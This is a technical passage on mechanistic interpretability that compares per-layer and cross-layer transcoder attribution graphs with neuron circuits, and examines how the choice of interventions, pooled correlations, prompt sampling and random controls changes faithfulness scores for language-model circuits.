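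Two graphs of the same prediction can support different explanations of it. For example, Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence passage "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for forms of "sell" combine with features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. In the cross-layer graph, the important features connect mostly to the first two layers, and the graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. A reader would conclude from the per-layer graph that the model mainly uses general grammar, but from the cross-layer graph that it has memorised the licence.

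The LessWrong post argues for the first reading. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new lists of verbs and on none of 20 control texts. Setting them to −0.7 times their original value changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. These results are good evidence that the features are general, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them to continue the real licence, because reversing a feature can push the output in a new direction as well as remove what the feature contributed. The post concedes that the cross-layer graph may be right in this case.

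The post recommends deciding between the two readings by breaking the connection between the layers in the underlying model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only repeats a feature from the earlier one, and fail if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

### Training transcoders to respond correctly

A transcoder could be trained on how it responds to changes in its input, as well as on its outputs. Olah tried this on his absolute-value network, where the transcoder had memorised the list that starts with three 1s.

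Suppose the memorised feature's activation is the sum of the first three entries minus 2, and the feature writes that activation to all three outputs. On the memorised list, each output is 1, which is correct. If researchers lower the first entry to 0.5, the feature's activation and all three outputs fall to 0.5, but in the real network only the first output changes. The transcoder has zero error on the memorised list, but its derivatives there are wrong because each output depends on entries that should not affect it.

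Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives introduced earlier):

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would be far too expensive. But if $v$ is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the average of

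$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

over many choices of $v$ equals the full penalty. Training can therefore use a few random directions at a time. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three affected entries remained slightly distorted.

Olah sees two difficulties in applying this to language models. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but barely activate, which would correct the derivatives without explaining anything. A perfect match may also not be desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the MLP's Jacobian contains one strong response for the concept and several weak ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. So a low similarity between Jacobians, such as the 0.3 for Gemma 3 4B, may exaggerate how badly a transcoder represents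 the mechanism. The penalty also covers only very small changes, so satisfying it wouldn't ensure accurate predictions for strong steering.

Another proposal to stop cross-layer transcoders from merging separate steps is to add up the lengths of a feature's output vectors separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs a penalty of $9w$ instead of $3w$. A commenter on the LessWrong post tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. This is a single informal report, and it didn't measure faithfulness.

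Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five layers, an 80-layer model would need about 400 sets of output vectors instead of more than 3,000, so training would also take less compute. Features could still merge steps within their five layers but could no longer skip from the start of the model to the end.

Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results. Even a higher score wouldn't have guaranteed correct responses to perturbations.

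### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can avoid learned stand-ins for the MLPs by building the graph from the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B. Without a transcoder, there is no reconstruction error and there are no learned features that could skip intermediate steps, so a neuron graph can't collapse a chain of neurons the way a cross-layer transcoder collapses the Copenhagen chain. This approach also needs no additional training.

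Arora and colleagues dispute the usual objection that explaining a behaviour takes too many neurons. They argue that earlier comparisons wrongly used the MLP's outputs after its second matrix, which mixes the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. In tests on subject–verb agreement, they kept the neurons with the highest attribution scores and set all the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing those 200 with their averages removed nearly all of it.

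These interventions took place in the original model, so they are strong evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but they don't test how accurately an edge predicts the effect of one neuron on another.

The attribution scores still come from a linearised version of the model, with frozen attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Two of the problems described above therefore remain. The method also has to linearise the neurons themselves, which a transcoder avoids. A neuron in this model multiplies two inputs:

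$$n = g\,\sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $g$ and $u$ are weighted sums of the residual stream and $\sigma(g)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with $g$. Arora and colleagues freeze $\sigma(g)$ and halve the gradient through the multiplication, so that the contributions of $g$ and $u$ add up to $n$ instead of $2n$.

Halving the gradient gives the correct total but understates the response to small changes. With $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the neuron's activation is about 5.28. Removing both inputs lowers it by 5.28, as the halved gradient predicts. Reducing both inputs by 10% lowers it by 21%, but the halved gradient predicts only 10%. A neuron graph can therefore list the right components but get the size of an effect wrong by a factor of two.

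Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons, setting weakly active neurons to zero, and found that both types of transcoder did substantially better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Arora and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues looked for units that work on any text, whereas Arora and colleagues selected neurons for one task, kept the average contribution of the rest, and compared the selected neurons with sparse autoencoders.

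Arora and colleagues also applied their method to a question like the one about Dallas and Austin. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. If a neuron graph and a transcoder graph both included a step like this, that would be useful evidence that the step isn't an artefact of the transcoder, but it wouldn't rule out errors that both graphs share, such as those from frozen attention.

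## How the design of the test changes the score

Two researchers can test the same attribution graph and get very different scores, because each has to decide what replaces a feature's activation, which pairs of features to compare, which prompts to use and what counts as a good result. Any of these choices can change the score as much as a real fault in the graph would.

### Matching the prediction to the intervention

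*FlyHack* gives an example from a simulated fly visual system rather than a language model. The network has 64 cell types and 604 classes of connection between them, few enough to test each class separately in ten trained copies of the network and for two responses to moving patterns.

A test can remove a connection by setting its current to zero or by holding it at an average measured on other films. The second method removes only the part of the signal that depends on the film being tested. Suppose connection P carries a current of 10, of which 9.5 is present on every film, and connection Q carries 3, all of it specific to this film. If each unit of current adds 1 to the output, setting P to zero lowers the output by 10 and setting Q to zero lowers it by 3. Replacing each current with its average lowers the output by 0.5 for P and 3 for Q, so Q now has the larger effect.

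A gradient-based score for setting a connection to zero is

$$w\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w},$$

where $w$ is the connection's strength and $M$ the measured output. This score had a mean Spearman correlation of about 0.89 with the effects of setting connections to zero, but only 0.126 with the effects of replacing them with their averages. Subtracting a term for the average current that the replacement puts back raised the second figure to 0.872.

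The unmatched score was still good at finding the most important connections. It ranked a connection with one of the 20 largest effects above one outside that group 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched score. A researcher who reported only this measure would hardly have noticed the mismatch. The rank correlation gives a very different result because 93% of all possible comparisons are between two connections outside the top 20.

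The size of the drop may be specific to this network, and one of the two responses was very weak in six of the ten copies. But tests of attribution graphs can have the same mismatch. The test on long conversations did, because it compared edge weights with the effect of adding a fixed amount of each feature.

### Earlier evidence from circuits

Researchers who study circuits had already encountered this problem. They usually test a circuit by keeping its components, replacing all other activations, and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated this test on a well-known GPT-2 circuit for choosing who receives an object. The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names.

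Replacing individual edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. When the researchers also kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Taking replacement values from a single other prompt instead of an average lowered the score, as did replacing activations at every token position.

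The score even depended on whether averaging across prompts came before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives $2.5/2.5$, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 75% and 200%, or 137.5%. The circuit matches the model on neither prompt, but only the second score shows a mismatch. Miller and colleagues found a similar spread in the GPT-2 circuit, which was reasonably accurate on average but not on many individual prompts.

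One study used tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. In one transformer, an edge carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Setting that edge to zero destroys information the program needs, but copying its value from another prompt changes nothing. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit therefore depends on which value replaces the original. Three search methods had looked imperfect when researchers compared their results with the circuit for zero replacement. All three recovered the reference circuit perfectly once the search and the reference used the same replacement and both described circuits in terms of edges.

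The score also depends on how much of the model the test keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared keeping only a circuit's selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Similarly, ablating a feature in an attribution graph removes all of the feature's outgoing edges, including those that researchers pruned from the graph. A large effect therefore shows that the feature matters but doesn't confirm any particular edge.

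### Combining strong and weak pairs

A score can also rise because of the pairs that researchers put together. Suppose a test covers four weak pairs of features and four strong ones, ranked from the smallest effect to the largest:

| Pair | Predicted rank | Observed rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weak 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Weak 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Weak 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
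| Strong 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Strong 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Strong 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Strong 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Within each group, the squared differences add up to 10 and the Spearman correlation is $1 - 60/60 = 0$. For all eight pairs together, it is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.76.$$

The predictions separate strong pairs from weak ones but give no information about the order within either group. Adding a third group of still stronger pairs with the same pattern would raise the combined correlation to 0.90.

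These numbers are invented and do not explain any published score. They show why a single correlation, such as the 0.72 for feature pairs in language models, is hard to interpret. Researchers could also report separate correlations for pairs grouped by layer distance or by predicted strength. *DifFRACT* reported its image and text streams separately, which revealed a difference that a single figure would have hidden.

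Combining prompts can also give misleading results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging a component's scores over a dataset assumes, without testing, that the model uses one mechanism throughout. If the model uses path X with an effect of 2 on half the prompts and path Y with an effect of 2 on the other half, both paths have an average effect of 1. The resulting circuit contains both paths and doesn't correctly describe what the model does on any single prompt.

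### How much results vary between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuits are when the data change. For every prompt in the GPT-2 task with two names, they calculated the exact effect of every edge. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For gradient estimates of the same effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

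They then searched for circuits repeatedly and compared the results using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across their models and tasks, the index averaged 0.561 when they resampled the prompts at random with replacement, 0.790 for new prompts from the same source, and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges at an index of 0.561 and about 89 at 0.799.

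The gap between resampled and new prompts is surprising because a simple average should vary about equally in both cases if the datasets are the same size. Paraphrasing was the mildest of the three tests, so a researcher who tries only a few rewordings may overestimate how stable a result is.

When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the prompts' token embeddings, the resulting circuit depended on the amount of noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an intermediate level. The search method's settings could matter even more. On a task about choosing a later year, one combination of settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the names in the prompts, or the order in which a search method examines attention heads, also changed the circuits.

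Different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models on a simple copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In four of the five models, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method could detect real differences, as it did in small models that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, three searches with different samples of prompts gave large overlaps, from 0.8 to 1.0.

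These results are relevant to tests that use only 20 prompts, such as the one that produced the correlation of 0.72. The precision of that average depends on how much the correlation varies from prompt to prompt. The variation in edge effects does not directly weaken the test, because each graph makes predictions only for its own prompt. If the correlation's standard deviation across prompts were 0.15, which would be plausible given the spread between graphs in the image generator, the 95% confidence interval for an average of 20 would be about ±0.07. The difference between 0.72 and the image generator's 0.68 could then easily be due to chance.

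Using more prompts narrows the score's confidence interval, to about ±0.02 with 200 prompts. Measuring thousands of feature pairs per graph can't replace using more prompts, because pairs from the same graph share a prompt and many of their features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used 1,000 examples per task to find circuits and 200 more to evaluate them. The confidence interval isn't valid if researchers pick prompts because the graphs look interesting.

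### Random features as a control

The control for an intervention can be features chosen by co-activation or random features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compared interventions with random ones on Gemma-2-2B, using a cross-layer transcoder. Their program groups the features in a graph by how they respond to a few related prompts, then labels each group. To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one answer, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model switched to the new answer. For example, they tried to change "Indianapolis" to "Saint Paul" on a question about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne.

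One control used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. Another used the most influential features in the graph, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. Attention patterns could change throughout. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the new answer.

| Question | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
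|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Book authors | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did far better on the first three questions. For painters, the comparison with influential features covered only 56 of the 90 swaps, and the difference was not statistically significant.

With standard settings, the random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups on three of the four questions. Depending on the question, the random features removed it in 74–88% of cases and the labelled groups in 38–93%. Removing the original answer is therefore very weak evidence for a graph, because many sufficiently strong disturbances do the same. A disturbance is much less likely to produce a particular new answer by accident.

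The high success rates also depend on a search. For every swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of labelled groups, adjusted the strength if necessary, and kept the best result. When they used all groups at a fixed strength, the success rate was 31.4% for state capitals and 6.7% for book authors. The search has the same effect as choosing the layer range that gives the strongest result. They could also adjust the strength for random features, but they made only three draws, so the labelled groups had more chances to succeed.

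Another control suggests that the extra chances were not the main reason for their success. The researchers used 22 features, grouped by hand for the prompt about Dallas, to steer questions about the other 49 states towards "Austin". This worked for 38 states. When they shuffled the labels among the same features and kept the same search, the steering worked for none.

For state capitals, the 0.7% success rate reported for the best of three random draws cannot be right as described, because a single draw succeeded in 4.6% of swaps and the best of three cannot do worse. Even if each success at the standard strength had involved a different swap, the best of three would have succeeded in only 13.8% of swaps, so the error probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

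A badly designed control can hide a real difference. In an early version of the Dallas experiment, the control used sets of the most influential features, which seemed to work for 63–82% of states. But the program had used the labels to pick the best subset of those features, and the control was meant to work without that information. When the researchers removed the labels, the rates fell to 2–12%.

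Beating a random control can also be too easy. In *FlyHack*, the cell types that biologists associate with motion outperformed all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 of 50 networks. But they met the researchers' criterion for reproducing the full network's tuning in only four. The random sets almost always scored zero, so nearly any success was enough to beat them.

### Labels and other prompts

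Agreement scores don't test whether a feature's label is right. They compare a feature's numbers in the graph with its numbers in the model, and renaming the feature changes neither. For example, one feature in Gemma's graph for the Dallas prompt is active on the word "is", so a reader might label it "is". On related prompts, it is also active on "the" and "as", in each case just before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore label it "Say (capital)", but the graph's rank correlation would be the same under either label.

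Swap experiments partly test labels, because a group of features labelled "Austin" should be able to make the model answer "Austin". They can't show that the label describes everything those features do on other texts.

A high score on one prompt also does not show that the graph holds for another. Birardi and Paulo compared the features for pairs of entities within each type of question, such as two cities, using five phrasings for each entity. The average overlap was between 0.29 and 0.47, and for every type of question it was higher in early layers than in late ones. This overlap was well above chance, but it measures only which features appear, so the edges between shared features could still differ.

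### A stronger test

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that suits this purpose. An attribution has to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and those interventions must keep the model in states that its training covered. Amplifying a feature to 20 times its activation would normally fail the second condition. A test of an attribution graph could build on this definition as follows:

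1. Choose the intervention in advance, keep activations within the range that ordinary text produces, and calculate the prediction for that exact intervention. A mismatch at this step reduced the correlation in the fly network from 0.872 to 0.126.
2. To test an edge from A to B, block only A's effect on B, then measure features beyond B. Ablating A removes all its edges, and the change in B itself is nearly certain.
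3. Report correlations separately for weak and strong pairs and for each distance between layers. Combining groups can turn a correlation of 0 into 0.76. Report errors in size too, because a ranking doesn't reveal them.
4. Draw about 200 prompts at random from a described population, and report the spread between prompts as well as the average. An average of 20 could easily be off by 0.07.
5. Choose steering strengths, layer ranges and feature groups on one set of prompts, then measure the score on another. Searching separately for each swap raised the success rate for book authors from 6.7% to 77.8%.
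6. Run the same experiment on random features with similar activations in the same layers, and give them as many attempts. Include a simple predictor such as the direct edge, since random features may be too easy to beat. If the test concerns the model's answer, count only the predicted new answer as a success.
7. Use each graph to predict the effects of interventions on reworded prompts and on prompts with different names. Comparing lists of features isn't enough, because different circuits can perform the same computation.
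8. Test labels separately by asking people who see only a feature's label to predict which new texts will activate it.

The main measurements would not take an unusual amount of compute. Ablating 30 features on each of 200 prompts, with three random controls per feature, takes 24,000 runs of the model. For comparison, Birardi and Paulo carried out 44,596 interventions.
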